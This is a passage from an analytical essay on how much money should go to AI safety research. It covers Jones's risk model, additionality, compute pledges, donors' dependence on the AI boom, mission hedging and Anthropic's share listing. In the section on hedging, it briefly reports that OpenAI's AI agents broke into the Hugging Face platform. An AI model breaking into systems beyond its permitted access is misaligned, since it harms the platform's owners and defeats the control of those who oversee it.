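For his main results, Jones replaces η with a curve on which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. He assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. If future generations are given no value, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

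| Change to Jones's assumptions | Best share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The answer averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

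These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. US GDP is about $85,000 per person, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each person about $134,000. In return, each person's risk of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. The March 2025 draft appears to weigh ten years of spending against the loss of one year's consumption. With this corrected, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk yields about 40 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend is zero.

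In the model, a tenfold larger risk exactly offsets the correction, so a 10% risk would again justify spending 15.8% of GDP. A 5% risk would justify about 8%, and the first dollar would bring about $2 of benefit. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though the survey did not ask specifically about the next ten years. Someone who accepts those estimates still has a case for a very large budget. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% also needs to value future generations. Counting one of them, as in the last row of the table, would justify about 2.7% of GDP.

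Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find that society should be willing to pay a lot to avoid the risks from AI, at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risks are as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun estimates. They contrast this with an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety, and call the underinvestment "colossal". But the 10% is for removing the danger with certainty, which no research programme offers.

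Some readers infer the value of more funding directly from such totals. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) uses Jones's paper to claim that funding is more than a thousand times too small. By 2026, 1% of American GDP was about 170 times what the 13 funders expected to give. Even a correct multiple of this kind would not show what the next $10 million achieves. Jones describes effectiveness by what spending a whole year's GDP would do, and nobody has measured how much risk a much smaller research budget removes.

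### Are there projects waiting for money?

As with data centres, the average result of past spending can be a poor guide to what the next dollar will achieve. GiveWell (2021) illustrates this with an invented example about mosquito nets. The first $1 million goes to the places with the most malaria and saves 200 lives, at $5,000 each. The next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves 250 lives, at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life, but a donor who gives after the first $1 million pays $8,000.

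How quickly returns fall in AI safety depends partly on how many good projects lack money. In 2026, a Manifund project called grantmaking.ai ran a small funding round in which 581 applicants competed for $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 projects, and 33 received money. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from that round, which suggests that small donors could still find worthwhile projects to fund.

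Large funders instead describe a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them" and that its own staff time is its main constraint. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post by one of its grant-makers, estimates that a new hire would direct over $30 million in the first year. The post argues that without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient was recruiting when its staff wrote both pieces, so they had a reason to stress the shortage.

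One commenter replied that five well-known groups could absorb another $10 million right away, and asked why Coefficient had not given it to them. Coefficient said that some groups want to rely less on it, some could spend the money usefully but less usefully than its other grantees, and others are waiting for someone to review their plans. An outside donor's dollar is worth most to the groups waiting for review, because it arrives sooner than Coefficient's would, and less where Coefficient has judged the extra work to be below its standard.

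Extra money can also raise pay without adding much research. Coefficient encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for staff, and AI companies are hiring from the same pool. If the number of capable safety researchers were fixed this year, a new grant would mostly raise their pay or move one of them between safety groups. Higher pay does more good if it draws people out of AI companies or into the field, which is also the purpose of grants for career changes. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, has made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them in 2026.

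### What would have happened without the grant

A grant's additionality depends on what other funders would have done without it, and GiveWell has the most developed way of estimating this. If a grant of G dollars leads another funder to withhold D dollars, and each of those dollars does v times as much good where it goes instead, then

value added = G − D + v × D

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a safety laboratory that would otherwise have received $6 million from another funder. The laboratory ends up $4 million better off. If the other funder instead spends its $6 million on safety work that is half as valuable per dollar, that contributes the equivalent of $3 million, so the grant adds $7 million in all. If the $6 million goes to something with no safety value, the grant adds $4 million.

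GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) applies this reasoning to malaria medicine. GiveWell put the chance that a large international funder would replace its money at 20% in Sokoto, a Nigerian state, and 65% in Togo. It assumed that funder's money would otherwise do about 14% as much good. If the other funder would have covered the full cost, the formula gives a dollar about 83 cents of its apparent value in Sokoto and 44 cents in Togo. GiveWell cites this as one important reason it rated the programme about 30 times as good as giving people cash in Sokoto, but only 11 times as good in Togo.

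A grant can also draw in other money, which GiveWell calls leverage. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, leading a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. Together they save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 with its money. GiveWell therefore credits the charity with 750 lives, at just under $7 each.

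The same reasoning reduces the value of many matching offers. Lightcone Commons, a new pool for safety grants, started with a promise of $10 million from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on condition that others put in $10 million. Tallinn already funds AI safety through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a donor whose dollar releases one of his may not be doubling her impact. If his dollar would otherwise have done 90% as much good through that fund, releasing it adds the equivalent of 10 cents.

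GiveWell admits that these probabilities are subjective guesses, and it sometimes tests them by checking whether other funders later paid for programmes it had turned down. Safety funders could do the same with the applicants they reject, which would be more useful than another estimate of the total shortfall.

How much a safety grant adds depends a lot on who receives it. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that the work is equally good in each case.

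| Recipient of $10 million | What others would have paid | Value of each dollar they save | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent group with no other backer | $0 | – | $10 million |
| Independent group that several safety funders like | $8 million | 0.8 | $8.4 million |
| University project that a science agency might fund | $3 million | 0.1 | $7.3 million |
| Safety team inside an AI company | $9 million | 0 | $1 million |

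FAR.AI, a research group, is the sort of organisation in the second row. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the group's backers. If one had stayed out, the others might have given more. Replacing the others' money loses little value as long as these funders share the same aims, since they give what they save to their next-best safety project. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, uses a model of this kind, in which funders agree on how much good each option does. If staff time is the limit, however, the money they save may go unspent for a year. If each saved dollar is worth $0.30 instead of $0.80, the grant in the second row would add only $4.4 million.

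When a grant funds AI safety research at a university, the money saved usually belongs to a government agency, which is likely to spend it on unrelated science. That matters less if the agency was unlikely to fund the project. The grant can also help train students who stay in the field.

The case for outside money is weakest for a company's own safety team. The company needs some of the team's work to sell its products and avoid scandals, and it can afford to fund that work itself. A grant may also free up money for making AI more powerful. If each dollar spent that way did 20 cents of harm, the grant in the last row would do $800,000 more harm than good. One commenter on the grant-makers' post called Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight. A grant to a company makes more sense when it buys something the company would not provide on its own, such as access for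 outside researchers.

### Reserving a share for safety

Governments or companies could instead set aside a fixed share of AI budgets for safety. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other leading researchers called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is far below that, although it is a share of computing power rather than money.

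In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) recalls a narrower promise that OpenAI made in 2023. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024 after both leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power. The pledge would have mattered less over time anyway, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that total had doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would have been 2.5% of the total by 2026.

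In 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from 2026, proposes publishing how companies divide their computing power, and Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its data. The paper discusses reserving resources for safety as one option but does not commit to a figure.

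Reserving computing power for safety takes it from other uses, and Gan's model estimates which use should give it up. The company in the model starts with 50% of its computing power on making AI models more capable, 5% on safety and 45% on serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety keeps new AI models on schedule but leaves customers with less. Moving it from capability research delays new AI models, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait.

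Whether computing power for safety should come from customers or capability research depends on the share of computing power customers would get once the race to build the most advanced models ends. In Gan's baseline, it should come from customers alone if their share would then be more than 63.5%, and otherwise partly from capability research. In one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of computing costs were for something other than serving paying customers. With a research share that large, it is better in Gan's model to cut capability research.

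In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% when safety gets more of the computing power early in the 18-month race and customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during it. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of assumed risks, not as estimates of the real ones.

The main weakness of a fixed share is that a company could meet its target by relabelling reliability work it was already doing for customers, which would add no safety. Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which would be harder to avoid by relabelling. If chips are about 60% of America's $581 billion of AI investment, a 1% tax would raise about $3.5 billion a year, nearly twice what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. Jones describes the race between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company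 keeps going because slowing down alone would not make it safer. That is a reason to expect companies to keep voluntary shares low.

### Safety work that speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more capable or easier to sell. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it in 2017, and OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Research by groups that mainly study AI can have the same effect. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Support us* that many of its projects, including a mathematics benchmark it made with OpenAI, "may help advance the state of the art", although this is not its goal. Coefficient recently renewed Epoch's funding with $68 million over three years.

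The additionality formula can include this harm. Suppose that, in the earlier example, faster AI development cancels a quarter of the value of the laboratory's safety work. The laboratory's extra $4 million is then worth $3 million. The other funder's $6 million still does $3 million of good elsewhere, so the grant adds $6 million instead of $7 million.

People disagree about whether faster progress is harmful. Gan cites work by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner showing that faster technological development can reduce total risk when stagnation is also dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is worth far more than it displaces might count the extra sales as a benefit. Either way, a donor who funds safety work that improves companies' products adds little, because the companies have good reason to pay for it themselves.

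Donors can add more by funding work that no company would pay for. The Coefficient grant-makers' post lists several such projects that still need founders, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for verifying agreements between developers, and more specialised outside auditors. A company has little reason to fund a scorecard that may rate it poorly, and an auditor paid by the companies it audits is less credible than one with independent funding.

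## What should safety funders do when their money depends on the AI boom?

Much of the money for independent safety work comes from people and foundations that own shares in AI companies or hyperscalers. If those shares fall, the field could lose a large part of its budget, and if they keep rising, it could receive more than it can spend well. Donors therefore have to decide when to spend and which assets to hold until then.

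### Where the donors' wealth comes from

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, depends on the boom most directly. Its tax filing valued its stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away only about $41 million in 2025, but 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to December 2026. That is still only 0.6% of its assets, and the money also funds programmes other than safety, including one on curing diseases.

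Dustin Moskovitz made the Facebook fortune behind Coefficient Giving before the AI boom. But Facebook's parent, Meta, is now a hyperscaler, and Moskovitz was among Anthropic's first outside investors in 2021, in a round that Jaan Tallinn led. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth is heavily exposed to AI.

Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund account for $1.31 billion, or 71%, of what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in 2026. An AI crash could affect that much of the giving, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the money came from AI. Only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million clearly depends on one AI company's shares, and the other donors may have sold many of their AI shares.

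The largest sums are still promises. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval, and will let its board add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The 5% is worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of Anthropic's stock-market listing in November (AsiaOne, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering*, 2026). The seven co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and the company matched some early employees' donations three to one (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026).

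*From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that these commitments together cover roughly a fifth of Anthropic's shares. At the listing price, those shares are worth about $300 billion, or 160 times what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

Little of this money may reach independent safety research. Anthropic says it does its safety research inside the company because the work also has commercial value, and its main example of what the fund might do is to help workers harmed by AI. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so unlike a private foundation it has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year or publish tax returns. The co-founders' pledges are not legally binding.

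AI employees also care about other causes. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, 2026) describes a group that gave to help farm animals. Coefficient has promised some of the future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

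### Should the boom get credit for the donations?

If the boom pays for safety work, its defenders should add to the value of AI investment only the difference between what the money achieves in safety and what it would have achieved otherwise. Most of a donation is a transfer. When a co-founder sells $280 million of shares and gives the money away, the buyers have $280 million less for something else. *Gilded Giving 2026*, a critical report on large donors (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that taxpayers also subsidise up to 73 cents of each dollar that the richest Americans donate.

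The 13 funders give about 0.19 cents for each dollar of worldwide AI investment. In the invented example at the start, one person found that AI lost 3 cents per dollar. Each dollar donated to safety would have to be worth about $17 to offset that loss, even if none of the donations would have happened without the boom.

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might accept a figure of $17, but would also have to count any danger the boom itself adds. Suppose a year of AI spending raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by one in 10,000. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to 340 million Americans is $340 billion, over 180 times the funders' yearly giving. To offset this harm, donations from the boom would have to remove about as much risk as the spending adds.

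### If the boom ends

Chen asked several people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One said that Claude's estimate was 10% and that their own guess would have been higher.

A crash would also make safety work cheaper, because AI companies would hire fewer researchers and rent fewer chips. To compare the two effects, suppose a safety group spends 60% of its budget on staff and 40% on computing power. If pay falls by 20% and the price of computing by 70%, the same work costs 40% less. For the table, suppose also that AI shares fall by 80%, other assets keep their value, and a donor who used to give $100 million cuts her giving in proportion to her wealth.

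| Share of the donor's wealth in AI companies | Donation after the crash | Work it buys, at the old prices |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $167 million |
| Half | $60 million | $100 million |
| All | $20 million | $33 million |

On these invented figures, a donor with half her wealth in AI could fund as much work as before. This is probably too optimistic, since AI companies make up about 40% of the American stock market and other shares would fall too. Another of Chen's commenters said that Anthropic employees seem to think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but the commenter wasn't sure they were right.

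Donors do not have to cut their giving in line with their wealth. If the OpenAI Foundation's holdings fell by 80%, it would still have about $33 billion, 18 times what all 13 funders expect to give in 2026. A foundation that gives a fixed percentage of its assets cuts its grants when their value falls, just as researchers become easier to hire. It can avoid this by promising fixed sums for several years. Groups hiring in the hope of future gifts are more vulnerable, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes nonprofits already preparing to expand.

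One commenter suggested that losing the money might not matter much, because funding would be worth less after a crash. That is plausible if the crash came because AI had stopped improving. But AI shares could collapse because competition had pushed prices down while the models kept getting better. Chen also raises the possibility that the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a rival. In both cases the donors would be poorer and the danger would remain. Open-weight models and second-hand chips would still be in use.

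### If the boom continues

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares. Anthropic has now listed. If a tenth of the $40 billion went to safety, annual safety funding would grow from the 13 funders' $1.85 billion to about $5.85 billion.

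A donor who expects this has a reason to give sooner. A common simplification is that doubling a field's money halves the value of the next dollar. On that assumption, a dollar that a donor invests now and gives away later is worth, compared with a dollar given today,

growth of the investment × chance that it is not too late × (field's money now ÷ field's money later)

If the donor's shares double in three years and there is an 80% chance that safety work can still make a difference by then, waiting does about half as much good as giving today (2 × 0.8 × (1.85 ÷ 5.85) ≈ 0.5). The shares would have to grow almost fourfold for waiting to do as much good.

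Coefficient's global health team has used similar reasoning to speed up its giving. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that the team expects other donors to give much more, so it wants to fund the best projects now, while saving a life costs less. Reid adds that charities need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. The second reason probably matters more in AI safety, where training a researcher takes years.

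The main argument for waiting is that the field can't spend much more money well today. Coefficient is short of grant-makers and has found surprisingly few excellent technical safety projects that were ready to start, as Peter Favaloro, one of its staff, wrote in 2025. If such limits halve what a dollar achieves today, giving now and waiting achieve about the same in the example. Later research may also be more useful, because researchers can then test the more dangerous models instead of guessing how they will behave.

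Spending to ease the limits themselves is the exception, because it makes later money more useful. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found ambitious safety projects, is one attempt to do this, and training grant-makers is another. If the boom continues, a donor who pays for a year's training in 2026 will help to spend a much larger sum in 2028. If it doesn't, the trained grant-makers could hire researchers laid off by AI companies.

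### Mission hedging

In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2019), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran argued that foundations should invest the money they keep for later in companies that cause the harm they are fighting, contrary to the usual advice. If a company's shares do best when it does the most harm, a foundation that owns them has more money when it needs it most. A climate foundation with oil shares, for example, would be richer in the years when the world burned the most oil. Roth Tran called this mission hedging. In a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea to other causes, including AI safety. If AI advances faster than people expect, AI shares should rise and safety donors who own them will have more to give.

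Ordinary diversification aims to make a donor's total wealth less volatile, while mission hedging accepts more volatility so that the donor has more money when each dollar does more good. Whether mission hedging works for AI safety depends on how much good a dollar does in a boom compared with a crash, and that depends partly on what other donors own.

Suppose AI shares have an even chance of rising by 80% or falling by 80%, while bonds keep their value. On average the two investments do equally well. Suppose also that safety work is three times as urgent in a boom as in a crash, and that the value of a dollar is

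urgency ÷ the field's total money

where the field's money is 1 today. If half of it is in AI shares, it becomes 1.4 in a boom and 0.6 in a crash. A safety dollar is then worth 3 ÷ 1.4, or 2.14, in the boom and 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, in the crash. The table shows the average good that one more donor can expect from a dollar invested in each way.

| Share of the field's money already in AI companies | Dollar in bonds | Dollar in AI shares |
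|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 2.80 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 2.10 |
| 62.5% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100% | 3.33 | 2.00 |

If no other safety donor owns AI shares, mission hedging increases the good this donor does by 40%. If all the others have their whole wealth in AI, bonds do 67% more good than AI shares, because this donor would be one of the few with money left after a crash. With these numbers, the field should have about five eighths of its money in AI companies, or none if safety work were no more urgent in a boom than in a crash.

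Anthropic stock could soon make up most of the wealth that might go to safety, though nobody knows the real proportion. A donor whose money comes from elsewhere therefore has little reason to buy AI shares as a hedge and some reason to avoid them. Donors who already own a lot could sell some and either give the proceeds away now or keep them in other assets. Anthropic's co-founders have each sold about $280 million of shares (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*). If they gave away 80% of that, the total would be nearly $1.6 billion before tax, or 85% of what the 13 funders expect to give in 2026.

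Share prices are also an imperfect guide to danger because they follow expected profits. The hedge would fail if a price war cut AI companies' profits while their models became more capable. Shares in chipmakers and power companies might follow the amount of AI in use more closely than shares in a single developer would, but they would also fall if spending on data centres stopped.

The hedge can also weaken the work it pays for. Coefficient funds Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Stan argues that such independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Funders whose wealth depends on Anthropic's share price may hesitate to pay for research that could lower it. Collins and colleagues, who write about philanthropy in general, criticise large donors for investing against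 their own stated missions. A hedging calculation doesn't include this risk, so donors who hold AI shares have a reason to leave decisions about particular grants to people who hold none.

### Does owning the shares speed up AI?

Buying new shares gives an AI company money to spend on chips and researchers, but this speeds up AI only if nobody else would have bought the shares. Anthropic's listing is a good test because banks published how many shares they were selling and reporters learned how many shares investors wanted to buy.

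Anthropic first offered 825 million shares for up to $64.35 billion. After investors placed orders worth nearly $500 billion, the banks raised the offer to 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The sale raised $81.3 billion. The banks then used their option to sell another 147 million shares, which took the total to $93.5 billion, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). A group of companies that included Google and Nvidia bought another $26 billion privately.

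A safety-minded investor who stayed away would hardly have reduced these sums, because any shares they turned down would have gone to someone whose order the banks had cut. Before the sale, bankers told investors that existing backers would have priority and that some others would get fewer shares than they expected, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026).

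Strong demand led Anthropic to raise about $17 billion more than it first planned, which gives a rough upper limit on one investor's effect. Spread over $500 billion of orders, the extra money comes to about 3 cents per dollar ordered. Investors received only about a sixth of what they ordered, so getting a dollar of shares took about $6 of orders. If every order counted equally, each dollar of shares bought gave Anthropic about 21 extra cents. The true figure is probably lower, because companies often set modest terms at first and expect to raise them, as The Straits Times notes. Ehsan also warns that the orders were not binding and that fund managers ask for more than they want.

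Anyone who now buys Anthropic shares on the stock market pays another shareholder, so the company receives nothing directly. The purchase may raise the share price very slightly, which helps the company if it sells more shares or pays staff in stock.

These figures are little help in judging Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million when the company had no product. Venture funds were already interested in AI and might have supplied the money if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not. If the funds would have taken three months longer, Tallinn and Moskovitz brought the company's later work forward by up to three months, which matters far more than the sum they invested. Their investment may also have made Anthropic more attractive to researchers who cared about safety.

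Whether Anthropic's earlier start was good depends on whether the company made its rivals more careful or mainly added a competitor to the race, and funding data cannot settle that. The question still matters in practice for new AI start-ups with few other backers, where a safety-minded investor can make the most difference, for better or worse.

### Redirecting AI money or adding safety money

People who worry about AI can try to persuade others to spend less on it, or to spend more on safety. In the earlier examples, one person found that AI investment loses 3 cents on the dollar, so by that estimate cancelling a dollar of it gains 3 cents. If an extra dollar for safety is worth $5, moving a dollar there from ordinary uses gains $4. An advocate would have to cancel about $133 of AI investment to do as much good as moving that one dollar.

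The danger from AI can change this result. If a year's spending of $1 trillion adds one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe, the expected harm to Americans is 34 cents per dollar spent, and cancelling a dollar gains 37 cents. Cancelling about $11 of AI investment would then match the safety dollar. But if other investors replaced four fifths of the cancelled spending, roughly as the Anthropic sale suggests they would, it would take about $54. If the added danger were ten times as large, cancelling $6 would be enough even with that replacement.

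Few advocates can affect AI investment, because a handful of company boards control most of it and their shareholders expect them to compete. But advocates who want more safety money can talk to people who have already decided to give. If the OpenAI Foundation spent another 1% of its assets on safety, it would add $1.67 billion a year, nearly as much as the 13 funders expect to give in 2026. An extra 1% from Anthropic's fund would add $750 million.

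The case for more safety funding also doesn't depend on whether the AI boom is wasteful. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* bases its case on companies' comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety, which a keen supporter of AI can accept. It also argues that safer technology can speed up progress. That argument may help persuade donors who owe their fortunes to AI, but people who want AI to slow down will see faster progress as a drawback.

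Many of these donors would otherwise give their money to other charities. GiveWell estimates that it costs $5,500 to save a life with mosquito nets, so moving $10 million from nets to safety research means nets save about 1,800 fewer lives. An advocate of the research should be able to say why it is worth more than saving those lives.

Governments have more power to redirect money than donors do. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a national wealth fund that would redirect some of the gains from AI to the public (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Such a fund would change who receives the profits but would not by itself slow AI or pay for safety research. The chip tax that Jones suggests could do both, by making data centres slightly more expensive and raising money for research. That money would depend less on AI companies' share prices than donations do, though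 it would still shrink if companies bought fewer chips.
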